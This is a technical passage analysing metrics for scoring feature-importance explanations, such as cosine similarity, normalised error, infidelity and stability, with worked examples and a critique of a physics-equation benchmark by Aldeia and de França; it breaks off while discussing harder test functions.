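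For a given direction, the bracket is smallest when r equals the cosine, provided the cosine is positive. Shrinking an explanation that points slightly the wrong way can therefore lower its error. Multiplying the swapped explanation by 12/13 cuts its NMSE from 0.43 to 0.41, although it still ranks the features in the wrong order. The effect is small here but grows as the direction gets worse, and for an explanation at right angles to the reference, the error is lowest at length zero. NMSE thus slightly favours explainers that shrink their scores, as LIME does when its complexity penalty pulls coefficients towards zero.

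At that best length, the bracket equals 1 − cos², so the cosine sets a lower limit on NMSE. For the reference (3, 2, 0), an explanation with a cosine of 0.9 has an NMSE of at least 0.19 × 2.79, or 0.53, however its scores are scaled.

### Why a cosine of 0.9 can mean little

The cosine cannot fall below 0 if no feature has a positive score in one vector and a negative score in the other, because none of the products in the numerator is then negative. A cosine of 0.9 may therefore be further from perfect than it looks on a scale from −1 to 1. Matching signs are common in physics, where a formula such as x₁·x₂ with positive inputs always has positive slopes, and even a crude linear model may get the signs right.

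Random rankings show how high the cosine can be without any knowledge of the function. Suppose an explainer ignores the model and gives the d features the scores 1 to d in random order, and the evaluator compares two such rankings. Each score averages (d + 1)/2, so the products add up to d(d + 1)²/4 on average. Both vectors always have the squared length d(d + 1)(2d + 1)/6. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the average cosine:

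3(d + 1) / (2(2d + 1))

With two features, the rankings score 1 if they match and 0.8 if they differ, so the average is 0.90. The average falls to 0.86 for three features, 0.83 for four and 0.82 for five, and approaches 0.75 as the number of features grows. With d features, even a completely reversed ranking scores (d + 2)/(2d + 1), which is 0.71 for three features and always above 0.5.

The physics benchmark contains a test of this kind. Aldeia and de França added an explainer that assigns random ranks each time it runs, expecting it to be the worst. Because their reference comes from running the same explainer on f, the benchmark compares one random ranking with another. For global explanations, the median cosine was between 0.80 and 0.90 for the ten types of model, and seven of the ten medians were 0.84 or 0.85. Aldeia and de França do not state the range of the ranks, but these values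 fit ranks from 1 to d. If the ranks started at 0, the average cosine would be 0.5 for two features and 0.6 for three, and would stay below 0.75 for any number of features. A real explainer's score of 0.98 in this benchmark is therefore best read on a scale from about 0.85 to 1, rather than from −1 to 1.

The baseline is very different if the random scores can be negative. The SHAP software library, for example, includes a random explainer for benchmarks that draws its scores from a normal distribution. If the scores have a mean of zero, every draw is as likely as its opposite, so the average cosine with any reference is 0. With few features, individual draws can still exceed 0.9 by chance. If the scores are independent and have equal variance, about 14% of draws do so for two features and 5% for three. The standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d for d features, so high scores by chance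 become rare as the number of features grows.

### A high cosine does not prove that the signs are right

Aldeia and de França describe cosine similarity as a measure of whether an explanation's scores have the same signs as the reference scores. They infer from values near 1 that even an inaccurate model can correctly indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the output, but this inference is safe only for features with large scores.

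In the running example at (0.2, 3, 1), where the mass is only 0.2 kilograms, the true gradient is (3, 0.2, 0). The explanation (3, −0.2, 0) wrongly implies that more acceleration reduces the force, yet its cosine similarity is 0.991 and its NMSE is only 0.03. Both metrics give little weight to features with small true scores.

An evaluator can calculate how high the cosine must be to rule out a wrong sign for feature j. The best that an explanation with the wrong sign can do is to give the feature a score very close to zero and get everything else right, so its cosine stays below

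√(1 − eⱼ²/‖e‖²)

This limit is 0.83 for acceleration at (2, 3, 1), where the reference is (3, 2, 0). A cosine above 0.83 therefore means that the explanation gives acceleration the correct sign. At (0.2, 3, 1) the limit is 0.998, so an explanation with a cosine of 0.99 could still have the wrong sign for acceleration.

Correct signs do not guarantee a high cosine similarity either. The explanation (1, 30, 0) has the same signs as (3, 2, 0), but their cosine similarity is only 0.58.

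### When the normaliser misbehaves

The denominator of NMSE comes from regression, where it measures how much the observed outputs vary. In regression, an NMSE of 1 means that a model does no better than predicting the average output every time. With explanations, features take the place of observations. In the running example, an explanation that gives all three features the average of the true scores, 5/3, has an NMSE of 1. But a regression data set may have hundreds of observations, while many explanations have only two or three scores, and the spread of so few numbers is a poor basis for scaling the error.

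#### Adding a dummy feature

Suppose the data had never included x₃. The reference would be (3, 2), with an average of 2.5 and a spread of just 0.5. The doubled explanation (6, 4) is still at a squared distance of 13, so its NMSE is 26 instead of 2.79. Adding more dummy features, all correctly scored as zero, reduces it further:

| Dummy features | Spread of the true scores | NMSE of the doubled explanation | Cosine similarity |
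|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 26.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 2.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 1.93 | 1 |
| 8 | 10.50 | 1.24 | 1 |

The explainer's error is the same in every row, but the spread grows with each dummy feature. The spread equals the reference's squared length minus a second term, the square of its total score, divided by d. The squared length stays at 13 and the squared total at 25, so the spread grows as d increases. The effect disappears only if the true scores add up to zero. An NMSE from a formula with two features is therefore not comparable with one from a formula with nine, even if the proportional error is the same.

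#### Features of nearly equal importance

The spread is zero if all features matter equally, and NMSE is then undefined. Without x₃, this happens to x₁·x₂ wherever mass and acceleration are equal. Near such a point, NMSE is defined but extreme. At (3, 3.05) the reference is (3.05, 3) and the spread is 0.00125, so an error of 0.1 in one score gives an NMSE of 8. At (2, 3) the same error gives 0.02. If 29 of 30 test points scored 0.02 and one scored 8, the average would be 0.29, about 14 times the typical value. Reporting the median as well as the average would reveal the problem.

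In their tests on four harder formulas, Aldeia and de França left some errors unnormalised. They explain that every feature has the same importance in these cases, so the variance is zero. These entries are plain errors in the units of the explanation, so they are not comparable with the normalised entries beside them. The reason is also puzzling for local explanations. The two formulas treat their features symmetrically, but a symmetrical formula still gives its features unequal scores at most points. For example, the gradient of x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) is (3, 2).

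Cosine similarity is too lenient in the same cases where NMSE is too harsh, which are those where the reference scores are nearly equal. Let c be the cosine between the reference and an explanation that gives every feature the same positive score. The factor in the linking formula that depends on the reference equals 1/(1 − c²). For the reference (3, 2, 0), c is 0.80 and the factor is 2.79. For (3.05, 3), c is 0.99997 and the factor is about 14,600. With the second reference, an explainer that gave both features the same positive score would get an almost perfect cosine, while one that made every score 10% too large would get an NMSE of about 146.

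A simple fix is to divide the squared distance by the reference's squared length instead of its spread. This gives the bracketed term in the linking formula, 1 + r² − 2r·cos. It equals 1 for the doubled explanation in every row of the table, because dummies do not affect it. It is undefined only if every true score is zero. The drawback is that an NMSE of 1 no longer corresponds to the explanation that treats all features as equal.

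### Zero vectors and units

Cosine similarity is undefined if either vector is all zeros, because a vector with no length has no direction. The gradient of a decision tree, for example, is zero almost everywhere. The reference can also be zero, and then NMSE is undefined too. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and each averages 1, the SHAP scores of x₁·x₂ at the average input are (0, 0, 0). Evaluators should report whether they skip such points or give them a fixed score. Skipping every point where a tree's gradient is zero would leave the tree's worst explanations out of the average.

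Very short reference vectors cause a milder version of the problem. At (0.01, 0.01, 1) the true gradient is (0.01, 0.01, 0). If an explainer overstates the slope for mass by 0.02 and understates the slope for acceleration by 0.02, the cosine is 0.45. At (2, 3, 1) the same two errors give a cosine of 0.99997. A plain average would weight the two cosines equally, although the slopes at the first point are too small to matter in practice.

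Changing the units of the output affects neither metric, but changing the units of a feature can affect both if the scores are gradients. With mass in grams, the reference (3, 2, 0) becomes (0.003, 2, 0) and the swapped explanation (2, 3, 0) becomes (0.002, 3, 0). The cosine rises from 0.92 to more than 0.999999 because the score for mass is too small to influence the angle. NMSE falls only from 0.43 to 0.38 because the error in the acceleration score remains. Multiplying each gradient by its feature's standard deviation before the comparison removes the effect of the feature's units. Scores that measure contributions do not need this correction.

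### Reporting a random baseline beside every score

Evaluators should report how an uninformed explanation, such as a random one, scores against the same references. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) notes that several earlier studies compared explainers with a random baseline to estimate the explainers' quality more reliably. Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend using a random explanation as a control to check that a metric behaves well in a given setting.

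The average cosine of a random explanation depends on how its scores are generated. Against the reference (3, 2, 0), normally distributed scores with a mean of zero average 0, random ranks from 1 to 3 average 0.74, and shuffling the true scores among the features averages 0.64. Giving every feature the same score is equally uninformed, though not random, and gets 0.80. A cosine of 0.75 is therefore far above the average for normally distributed scores but below the value for equal scores.

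Shuffling the explainer's scores among the features gives a fair default baseline. It preserves the sizes and signs of the scores, so any advantage over the baseline must come from assigning them to the right features. For the linear model in the three-point example, the shuffled explanations have an average cosine of 0.61 and an average NMSE of 1.73, while the original explanations have 0.90 and 0.37. The model's explanations therefore contain information about which feature matters, despite the bad third point.

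Subtracting the baseline from each score and dividing by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score puts the results on a common scale, where 0 is no better than shuffling and 1 is perfect. For the cosine, this is (0.90 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.73 using the unrounded inputs. Rescaled scores can be negative because an explainer can do worse than shuffling. For example, an explainer that reversed every sign would have a cosine of −1 before rescaling.

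Randomly shuffling the true scores among the features gives a baseline for NMSE. The average NMSE is then always 2, whatever the number of features, as long as the scores are not all equal. The doubled explanation has an NMSE of 2.79, which is worse than this baseline, even though doubling the scores keeps the features in the right order. Comparing NMSE with a baseline therefore doesn't make it the right metric for a reader who wants to know which feature matters more.

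### What other measures keep and discard

Evaluators use many other measures to compare explanations. DFKI lists squared error, rank correlation, overlap between the top features, and scores such as precision, which require first dividing the features into important and unimportant. The table uses some of these to compare explanations with the reference (3, 2, 0). It also covers two more mistakes in explanations, a reversed sign for acceleration and a score of 1 for the dummy.

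| Measure | Doubled (6, 4, 0) | Swapped (2, 3, 0) | Sign reversed (3, −2, 0) | Dummy credited (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| NMSE (lower is better) | 2.79 | 0.43 | 3.43 | 0.21 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 3.61 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

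**Euclidean distance** is the square root of NMSE's numerator. It is sensitive to differences in both size and direction, and dummy features correctly scored zero do not affect it. However, it has the same units as the explanation, so a distance of 1 may be small for one formula and large for another. Using it instead of cosine distance can also change how explanation methods rank, as it did for LIME and MAPLE in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests.

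**Rank correlation** keeps only the order of the scores. The table reports Spearman's version, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Random rankings average 0 for any number of features, so it lacks the cosine's inflated baseline. But it gives a 1 to the explanation that credits the dummy, because the dummy still comes last. It also penalises swapping two features with nearly tied scores as heavily as swapping two features that are adjacent in rank but far apart in score.

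**Sign agreement** is the share of features whose score has the same sign as the reference, counting zero as its own sign. It directly measures what Aldeia and de França use the cosine to assess. It is the only measure in the table that gives features with tiny scores as much weight as those with large ones, which makes it sensitive to noise. A score of 0.000001 for a dummy feature counts as a full error, so the evaluator needs a threshold below which scores count as zero.

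**Top-k overlap** is the share of the explainer's top k features that are also in the true top k, whatever their order or attribution values. Dai and colleagues use this measure to compare explanations with the weights of a logistic regression. The choice of k can determine the score. The swapped explanation scores 0 for k = 1 and the maximum of 1 for k = 2. When k equals the number of features, every explanation scores 1.

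Dai and colleagues also select the k features with the largest signed scores, rather than the largest absolute values. With k = 2, the top features in the explanation with the reversed sign are mass and the dummy, because the dummy's score of 0 is larger than acceleration's −2, and the overlap is 0.5. Ranking by absolute value would select mass and acceleration and give an overlap of 1.

Preprocessing choices can affect the result as much as the choice of measure. Quantus lists normalisation and whether scores are signed or unsigned among the settings that usually affect results significantly. Taking absolute values raises the cosine of the explanation with the reversed sign from 0.38 to 1. Min-max scaling, which DFKI describes as widely used, maps the lowest score in each explanation to 0 and the highest to 1. It turns (3, 2, 1) into (1, 0.5, 0), which removes the credit the explanation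 wrongly gave to the dummy.

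## What changes when the explanation is global?

A global explanation (φ) is one vector for a whole dataset, so the evaluator compares it with a single reference. To produce that vector, an explainer reduces many predictions to a few numbers, and no metric applied afterwards can detect errors lost in this step.

A global explanation mainly loses the signs of the attributions, which matter most when features can be negative. Suppose x₁ is now an electric charge and x₂ the strength of an electric field. The product f = x₁·x₂ is still a force, but it can point either way. Let x₁, x₂ and the dummy x₃ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The output then has mean 0 and variance 1/9.

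### How explainers build a global vector

One approach is to explain every prediction and average the local scores. A plain average fails here because the slope for x₁ is x₂, which is positive as often as it is negative, so the slopes average 0. The SHAP software therefore averages absolute values, and Aldeia and de França do the same. The mean absolute slopes are (0.5, 0.5, 0). SHAP splits each output equally between x₁ and x₂, and its mean absolute scores are (0.125, 0.125, 0).

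Aldeia and de França describe this average of absolute slopes for partial effects, but their formula first fixes the other features at a representative value. If that value is the mean, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are always 0. The global explanation is then (0, 0, 0), even though x₁ and x₂ completely determine the output.

Morris sensitivity averages finite differences. Moving x₁ by a step Δ changes the output by Δ·x₂, so the ratio of output change to step is x₂ for any step size. Aldeia and de França average the signed ratios, as Morris did, so positive and negative values cancel and the result is again zero apart from sampling noise. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, recount that later researchers switched to absolute ratios to prevent this. The absolute version approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0) here as the step shrinks and the sample grows. Morris's original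 method also reported the standard deviation of the ratios, which is 0.58 for both x₁ and x₂ and would show that they matter, but the benchmark uses only the mean.

Permutation importance and SAGE instead measure how much a feature affects the model's accuracy. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such methods from averaged SHAP scores, which are computed without the true outputs. Shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error of a perfect model from 0 to 2/9, twice the variance of the output. R² falls from 1 to −1, so the permutation importance of x₁ is 2.

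Permutation importance can be 2 even though the best possible R² is 1. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for a perfect model with independent features and squared error, permutation importance is always twice the total Sobol' index, which is the average variance that remains when every feature but one is known. Withholding the feature and using the best possible model of the others raises the error by only the index itself, according to a theorem in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024). In the example, that increase is 1 in units of R². Shuffling raises the error more because the model still uses x₁, now with a false value, instead of ignoring it.

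SAGE measures how much each set of features improves prediction. Knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the force, because x₂ may have either sign. Knowing both removes all of the variance, 1/9, which SAGE splits equally between them, giving (1/18, 1/18, 0). Aldeia and de França write the SAGE formula with mutual information in place of the original loss. Covert and colleagues derive the mutual-information version for an ideal classifier, but for an ideal regression model with squared error, the quantity is explained variance.

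All the non-zero vectors so far point in the same direction, but only because x₁ and x₂ have equal effects. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, the mean absolute gradient is (3, 1, 0), whereas permutation importance and SAGE both give x₁ nine times the score of x₂, because squared error grows with the square of the effect. Computing the reference with the same explainer avoids comparing vectors built in these different ways.

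#### When features are correlated

Shuffling can produce inputs that never occur, such as retired children. Borgonovo and colleagues object that a fitted model has to extrapolate at these points, which makes its importance scores unreliable. A known formula usually remains valid there. With correlated features, a gap between permutation importance on f̂ and on f may therefore mostly reflect the model's behaviour on impossible data rather than real data.

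Ewald and colleagues give an extreme case in which the model is x₁ − x₂, the two features are exact copies of each other, and neither is related to the target. The model always predicts 0 on the original data. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match between the copies. If both features and the target have a variance of 1, the squared error rises from 1 to 3, so x₁ gets a score of 2 even though it is irrelevant to the target.

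Correlation also affects SAGE, whose exact form can assign importance to features the model does not use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that this makes the list of important features unmanageable. In practice, Covert and colleagues use an approximation that fills in missing features independently of the known ones, so an unused feature gets zero importance.

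### A perfect global score for a reversed model

Cosine similarity and normalised error use the same formulas for global vectors, with φ in place of ψ. Aldeia and de França report only these two for global explanations because their definitions of infidelity and stability require a point and its neighbourhood.

Now suppose that a model has learned f̂ = −x₁·x₂, so it predicts every force in the wrong direction. Its gradient is (−x₂, −x₁, 0), the exact opposite of the true one. The local cosine is −1 at every point where it is defined, and the local NMSE lies between 4 and 12. The global results depend on the explainer:

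| Global explainer | On x₁·x₂ | On −x₁·x₂ | Cosine | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gradient | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | (0.125, 0.125, 0) | (0.125, 0.125, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, other features at their mean | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | undefined |
| Morris, signed mean | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | undefined |
| Permutation importance | (2, 2, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) | −1 | 12 |
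| SAGE | (1/18, 1/18, 0) | (−1/6, −1/6, 0) | −1 | 48 |

The absolute values hide the reversal, so the first two explainers give the model a perfect score. Permutation importance and SAGE detect it because they use the true outputs. The reversed model has an R² of −3, and shuffling either feature raises it to −1, which makes the importance negative. Covert and colleagues use the same property to find corrupted data. When they shifted the month by one in a test set of bank marketing records, that feature's SAGE score dropped far below its usual level.

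On real samples, the undefined entries become numbers, which may be worse. Suppose the sample means of x₁ and x₂ are 0.02 and 0.01. With the other features fixed at their means, the reference is (0.01, 0.02, 0). The model x₁·x₂ + 0.05·x₁ is nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.99. However, its explanation is (0.06, 0.02, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71. For the same model, the mean absolute gradient has a cosine similarity above 0.999.

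#### An error that accuracy does not reveal

The reversed model has an R² of −3, so nobody would use it, but a model with a high R² can also have reversed gradients. One such model returns −x₁·x₂ when both features lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and x₁·x₂ otherwise. Its R² is 0.94 because the forces in this central region are small, but the region contains a quarter of the data, and every local gradient there points the wrong way.

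The average local cosine is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The mean absolute gradient is still (0.5, 0.5, 0), with a cosine of 1 and an error of 0. Permutation importance and SAGE no longer reveal the problem either, as both have a global cosine of 1, and the permutation scores fall only from 2 to 1.94. They revealed the fully reversed model because its predictions were terrible, and they don't separately measure whether the direction of an effect is wrong.

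Aldeia and de França conclude from their global cosines that most combinations of model and explainer can indicate "the correct sign of the effect of each feature", but the way the global scores are constructed does not support this. Mean absolute scores contain no signs, and the sign of a permutation or SAGE score shows whether a feature helps or harms accuracy, not the direction of its effect. Of the benchmark's global explainers, only Morris sensitivity with signed ratios retains a direction, and its positive and negative effects can cancel out. Vectors without negative scores also have high cosines by default, so a value near 1 is weaker evidence here than it looks.

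#### Ties

NMSE's problem with equally important features is more common with global vectors. If a function treats its features alike and the features have the same distribution, their global scores are equal. Without the dummy feature, the global reference for x₁·x₂ is (0.5, 0.5), so its spread is zero and NMSE is undefined. Estimating the reference from 1,000 points gives a spread of about 0.00008, and an error of 0.05 in one score then produces an NMSE of about 30.

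### Averaging scores or averaging explanations

The central reversal has an average local cosine of 0.5 and a global cosine of 1, and both numbers are correct. The local value is the mean of many comparisons. The global value comes from a single comparison, which the evaluator makes after the explainer has averaged the explanations.

The average of local cosines is the right measure to report when people will receive explanations of individual predictions. An engineer who asks whether a stronger field would increase the force on a particular charge needs the correct sign at that point, and in the example the sign is wrong at a quarter of the points. The share of points with a negative cosine is worth reporting beside the average, because an average of 0.5 could also come from a model that is moderately wrong everywhere.

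The cosine of averaged explanations is the right measure to report when people will use the global vector itself, for example to decide which sensors to install. The features x₁ and x₂ matter equally and x₃ does not matter, and the partly reversed model gets this right. This cosine is also the only option for permutation importance and SAGE, because the benchmark has no local version of either.

Even without sign changes, the average local cosine differs from the cosine between averaged explanations, because the first weights every point equally while points with large scores dominate the second. The earlier linear model, which returns (3, 2, 0) everywhere, had an average local cosine of 0.90 over three test points. Averaging the three references first gives (2.33, 3.33, 0), and the cosine rises to 0.93, although the explanation still ranks the wrong feature first.

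Absolute values also stop random errors from cancelling. Suppose an explainer adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every local gradient score. As the data grow, the signed average for the dummy feature would approach 0, but the mean absolute score approaches 0.24. The global explanation becomes (0.545, 0.545, 0.24), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the reference and an NMSE of 0.37.

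#### Averaging over models

The same choice arises when an analyst trains several models on one dataset. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging the models' importance scores with averaging their predictions and explaining the combined model. Suppose one model is x₁·x₂ + 0.3·x₃ and another is x₁·x₂ − 0.3·x₃. Each has a mean absolute gradient of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), so the average explanation is the same and has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true one. The average of their predictions is x₁·x₂, so the combined model's explanation matches the true one exactly.

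Paillard and colleagues show that averaging predictions reduces the models' error, which averaging importance scores cannot do. They recommend averaging predictions especially for flexible models. Aldeia and de França train each model that has a random element 30 times per dataset and summarise the separate scores, so their results describe a typical single model, and an ensemble might have done better.

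### Global counterparts of infidelity and stability

The easiest way to make infidelity or stability global is to average the local values over a dataset. This works for gradients and SHAP, but it evaluates the local explanations rather than the global vector.

Inserting φ into the local infidelity formula does not work. With perturbations of σ = 0.1, the mean absolute gradient (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an average infidelity of 0.0118. A vector of zeros scores 0.0068, and the local gradients score 0.0001. The global vector does worse than the vector of zeros, which predicts no change, because it implies that raising x₁ always raises the force.

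A better global counterpart to infidelity replaces the change in output with a change in predictive power. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE scores minimise a weighted squared error between the summed scores of a set of features and the accuracy the model gains from that set. The same weights make Shapley values optimal for infidelity. The minimum error can be above zero. In the running example, the SAGE scores imply that x₁ alone explains half the variance, but it explains none.

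To test the idea, the researchers drew thousands of feature subsets from five datasets, retrained a model on each subset, and correlated the model's performance with the subset's total importance. On bike rentals, the only regression task, the correlation was 0.982 for SAGE and 0.980 for permutation importance. SAGE came first on three of the five datasets, usually by a small margin. The test needs no known function, but because it retrains the model, it measures the information in the data more than the behaviour of one fitted model.

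The natural counterpart of stability for a global explanation is how much the global vector changes when the data change. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that analysts compute global scores on a finite sample and then apply them to a whole population. The true function again provides a reference level, which is the change expected from sampling alone. For x₁·x₂, the mean squared distance between the mean absolute gradients of two independent samples of n points is 1/(3n), or 0.011 for 30 points and 0.0003 for 1,000. Variation beyond this level must come from training or from randomness in the explainer. Rankings are less stable. Because x₁ and x₂ are tied, two samples agree on the top feature only about half the time, whatever their size.

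In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured this kind of stability on real tabular data by retraining models on random splits. Global explanations were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable explanations. The researchers treat stability as a prerequisite for reliability.

Resampling cannot reveal an error that every retrained model shares. A linear model cannot represent x₁·x₂, and on this range its best slopes are all zero. When it is trained repeatedly on 1,000 points, its slopes are close to zero every time, so its global explanation is very stable, but the NMSE against the true explanation (0.5, 0.5, 0) is about 2.8.

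## What did the four metrics show on 100 physics equations?

Aldeia and de França computed all four metrics for ten kinds of model, trained on data from 100 physics equations. The study appeared in *Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines* in 2022 and as a preprint in 2024, so its results describe the models and software of 2022. It extends *Measuring Feature Importance of Symbolic Regression Models Using Partial Effects* (Imai Aldeia and de Franca, 2021), which points out that the partial derivatives of a known formula give the true local effect of each feature. Both papers focus mainly on symbolic regression, and the benchmark tests whether the formulas that symbolic regression finds are easier to explain correctly than neural networks or ensembles of decision trees.

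### Equations, models and explainers

The equations come from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Udrescu and Tegmark introduced them as a test for symbolic regression in 2020, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). They range from the force on a charge in an electric field (the running example x₁·x₂) to Einstein's rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). The data contain only variables that appear in the formula, so there are no dummy features.

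For each equation, Aldeia and de França drew 1,000 training points at random from an existing set of a million. They generated 30 test points by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range of each feature. Neither set contains noise. They tuned each model by cross-validation, trained it, and ran the explainers on both the model and the true equation. If training involved chance, they repeated it 30 times.

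Three of the models are simple enough to read directly: linear regression, lasso (linear regression with a penalty that removes weak features) and a single decision tree. Five are harder to read: a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many trees, a neural network, a support vector machine, and k-nearest neighbours, which averages the outputs of the closest training points. The last two, Operon and ITEA, are symbolic regression programs, which evolve formulas by altering them at random and keeping the better ones. Operon allows formulas of almost any structure, while ITEA allows only weighted sums of terms, each of which applies one function, such as a cosine, to a product of powers of the features.

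The local explainers were partial effects, LIME, ELA, SHAP and integrated gradients. The global ones were partial effects, SHAP, SAGE, permutation importance and Morris sensitivity. Partial effects and ELA ran only on the linear models and the two symbolic regression programs. Infidelity and stability used perturbations with a scale factor λ of 0.001. The baselines were the random explainer and, for these two metrics, each explainer's score on the true equation.

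### Many of the formulas were exactly right

Operon and ITEA made the most accurate predictions, and the three simple models made the least accurate. Aldeia and de França also checked whether each program had found the true equation by subtracting it from the fitted formula and testing whether the difference simplified to zero. Together the two programs recovered about 42% of the equations, but only 7% were found by both.

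ITEA recovered more than Operon, partly because its restricted form can express almost half of the benchmark equations. For instance, the product x₁·x₂ is a single ITEA term. Aldeia and de França developed ITEA themselves, as Imai Aldeia's publication list shows, and the choice of equations suits it.

When f̂ is the same formula as f, an explainer without random error returns the reference, so the cosine is 1 and the normalised error is 0 even if the explainer is flawed. Part of symbolic regression's advantage in the results below therefore comes from finding the equation.

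### Local explanations

Almost every combination of model and explainer had a median cosine similarity close to 1, so the normalised error separated them better. Operon and ITEA gave the explanations closest to the reference with every explainer except LIME. SHAP had comparatively small errors on the models that are hard to read.

LIME's errors were similar for all ten models, probably because LIME draws random samples for both the reference and the explanation. If two runs of LIME on the same function differ, a better model can't bring the error below that difference.

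#### Infidelity and ELA

With λ = 0.001, the perturbations are so small that explainers that estimate slopes get lower infidelity. Suppose the features in the running example vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. At (2, 3, 1), infidelity is then 0.000001 for the gradient (3, 2, 0) and 0.001, a thousand times as much, for the contributions (3, 3, 0). The benchmark's infidelity scores are therefore poor evidence that partial effects are better than SHAP or integrated gradients.

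ELA also estimates slopes, but it was the only explainer with worse infidelity than random ranks. Aldeia and de França interpret this as sensitivity to small changes in the input, which infidelity cannot measure because it keeps the explanation fixed. Their other suggestion, a shortage of nearby data, is more convincing. If 1,000 points fill a cube evenly, the ten nearest to a given point extend to about 13% of the cube's side, roughly 15 times the standard deviation of the perturbations. ELA therefore fits its line to a much wider region than the perturbations cover. Using all million available points would shrink the distance tenfold with three features, but only fourfold with five.

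ELA did well on Jaccard stability, the share of neighbours with the same top feature. Two nearby points have mostly the same nearest neighbours in the data, so ELA fits nearly the same line to both, even if the line is wrong.

#### Stability and step functions

Integrated gradients had worse stability than random ranks on the tree ensembles and k-nearest neighbours. These models are step functions, whose output is constant within a region and jumps at its edge. Integrated gradients estimates slopes at a limited number of points between the baseline and the input, and most of those slopes are zero.

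For example, suppose the output jumps by 1 somewhere on a path of length 1. The explainer samples 50 points and estimates the slope at each by moving the feature by 0.001, so there is only a 5% chance that one of these moves crosses the jump. If one does, the estimated slope there is 1/0.001 = 1,000 and the feature's score is 1,000/50 = 20. Otherwise the score is 0. The correct score is 1, which is the average over many runs, but no single run gives it. Moving to a neighbouring input shifts the sampled points, so the score can change from 0 to 20.

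The comparison with random ranks is less informative than it appears because the two are on different scales. Two random rankings of three features have an average squared distance of 4 for any equation, whereas integrated gradients are in the units of the output. An equation with outputs in the thousands could therefore make even a fairly stable explainer look worse than random. Better evidence of instability is that integrated gradients were much more stable on other models of the same equations, which have the same units.

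On Operon and ITEA, the infidelity and stability scores were very close to those on the true equations. Aldeia and de França conclude that partial effects and SHAP were the most robust explainers. The test was easy for partial effects, because they ran only on smooth formulas and never on the step functions that caused trouble for integrated gradients. SHAP ran on all ten models, so the evidence for its robustness is stronger.

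Partial effects were also the fastest. Their median running time on Operon's formulas was 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.75 for integrated gradients, 1.09 for SHAP and 2.93 for LIME. On random forests, integrated gradients took 167 seconds.

### Global explanations

The table gives the median global cosine similarity over the equations for five of the ten models.

| Explainer | Linear regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Operon | ITEA |
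|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial effects | 0.99 | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Morris sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random ranks | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Every real explainer had a cosine similarity between 0.98 and 1.00 on every model it ran on. Random ranks scored between 0.80 and 0.90, because the cosine between two sets of positive scores is high even when the scores are random. Linear regression was among the least accurate models, but its partial effects had a slightly higher median cosine than Operon's.

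Aldeia and de França report that symbolic regression outperformed the other models with every explainer, but the cosine similarities do not show this. For SAGE, XGBoost and k-nearest neighbours both scored 1.00, while the symbolic regression methods Operon and ITEA scored 0.99. The claim depends on the normalised error, which was much higher for the linear models than for symbolic regression. Morris sensitivity's error depended most on the model's accuracy, while the other explainers had a small error on every model except the linear ones.

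The medians don't rule out bad results on individual equations. ITEA's partial effects have a median of 1.00 and an interquartile range of 0.00, so the middle half of the results are practically perfect, but up to a quarter could still be much worse.

The differences among the random explainer's scores are probably noise. The interquartile range is between 0.14 and 0.18 for each of the four models whose training is deterministic, and 0.04 for the other six. Since the explainer does not use the model, those six probably have a smaller spread because they had 30 runs per equation, which averaged out the random variation.

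### Four harder functions

Aldeia and de França added four functions that researchers commonly use to test symbolic regression. Two of them contain dummy features.

| Name | Formula | Dummy features |
|---|---|---|
| Korns-11 | 6.87 + 11·cos(7.23x³) | y, z, v, w |
| Korns-12 | 2 − 2.1·cos(9.8x)·sin(1.3w) | y, z, v |
| Vladislavleva-4 | 10 / (5 + Σ(xᵢ − 3)²), with five features | none |
| Pagie-1 | 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴) | none |

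The Korns functions oscillate too fast to learn from 1,000 points. In Korns-11, x runs from −50 to 10, so the training points are 0.06 apart on average. Near x = −50, the cosine completes about 500 cycles over that distance. On both functions, Operon, ITEA and the neural network did worse than predicting the same average value every time. Their mean absolute errors were between 7.3 and 7.7 on Korns-11, against about 7.0 for the constant prediction, and between 0.87 and 0.92 on Korns-12, against about 0.85.

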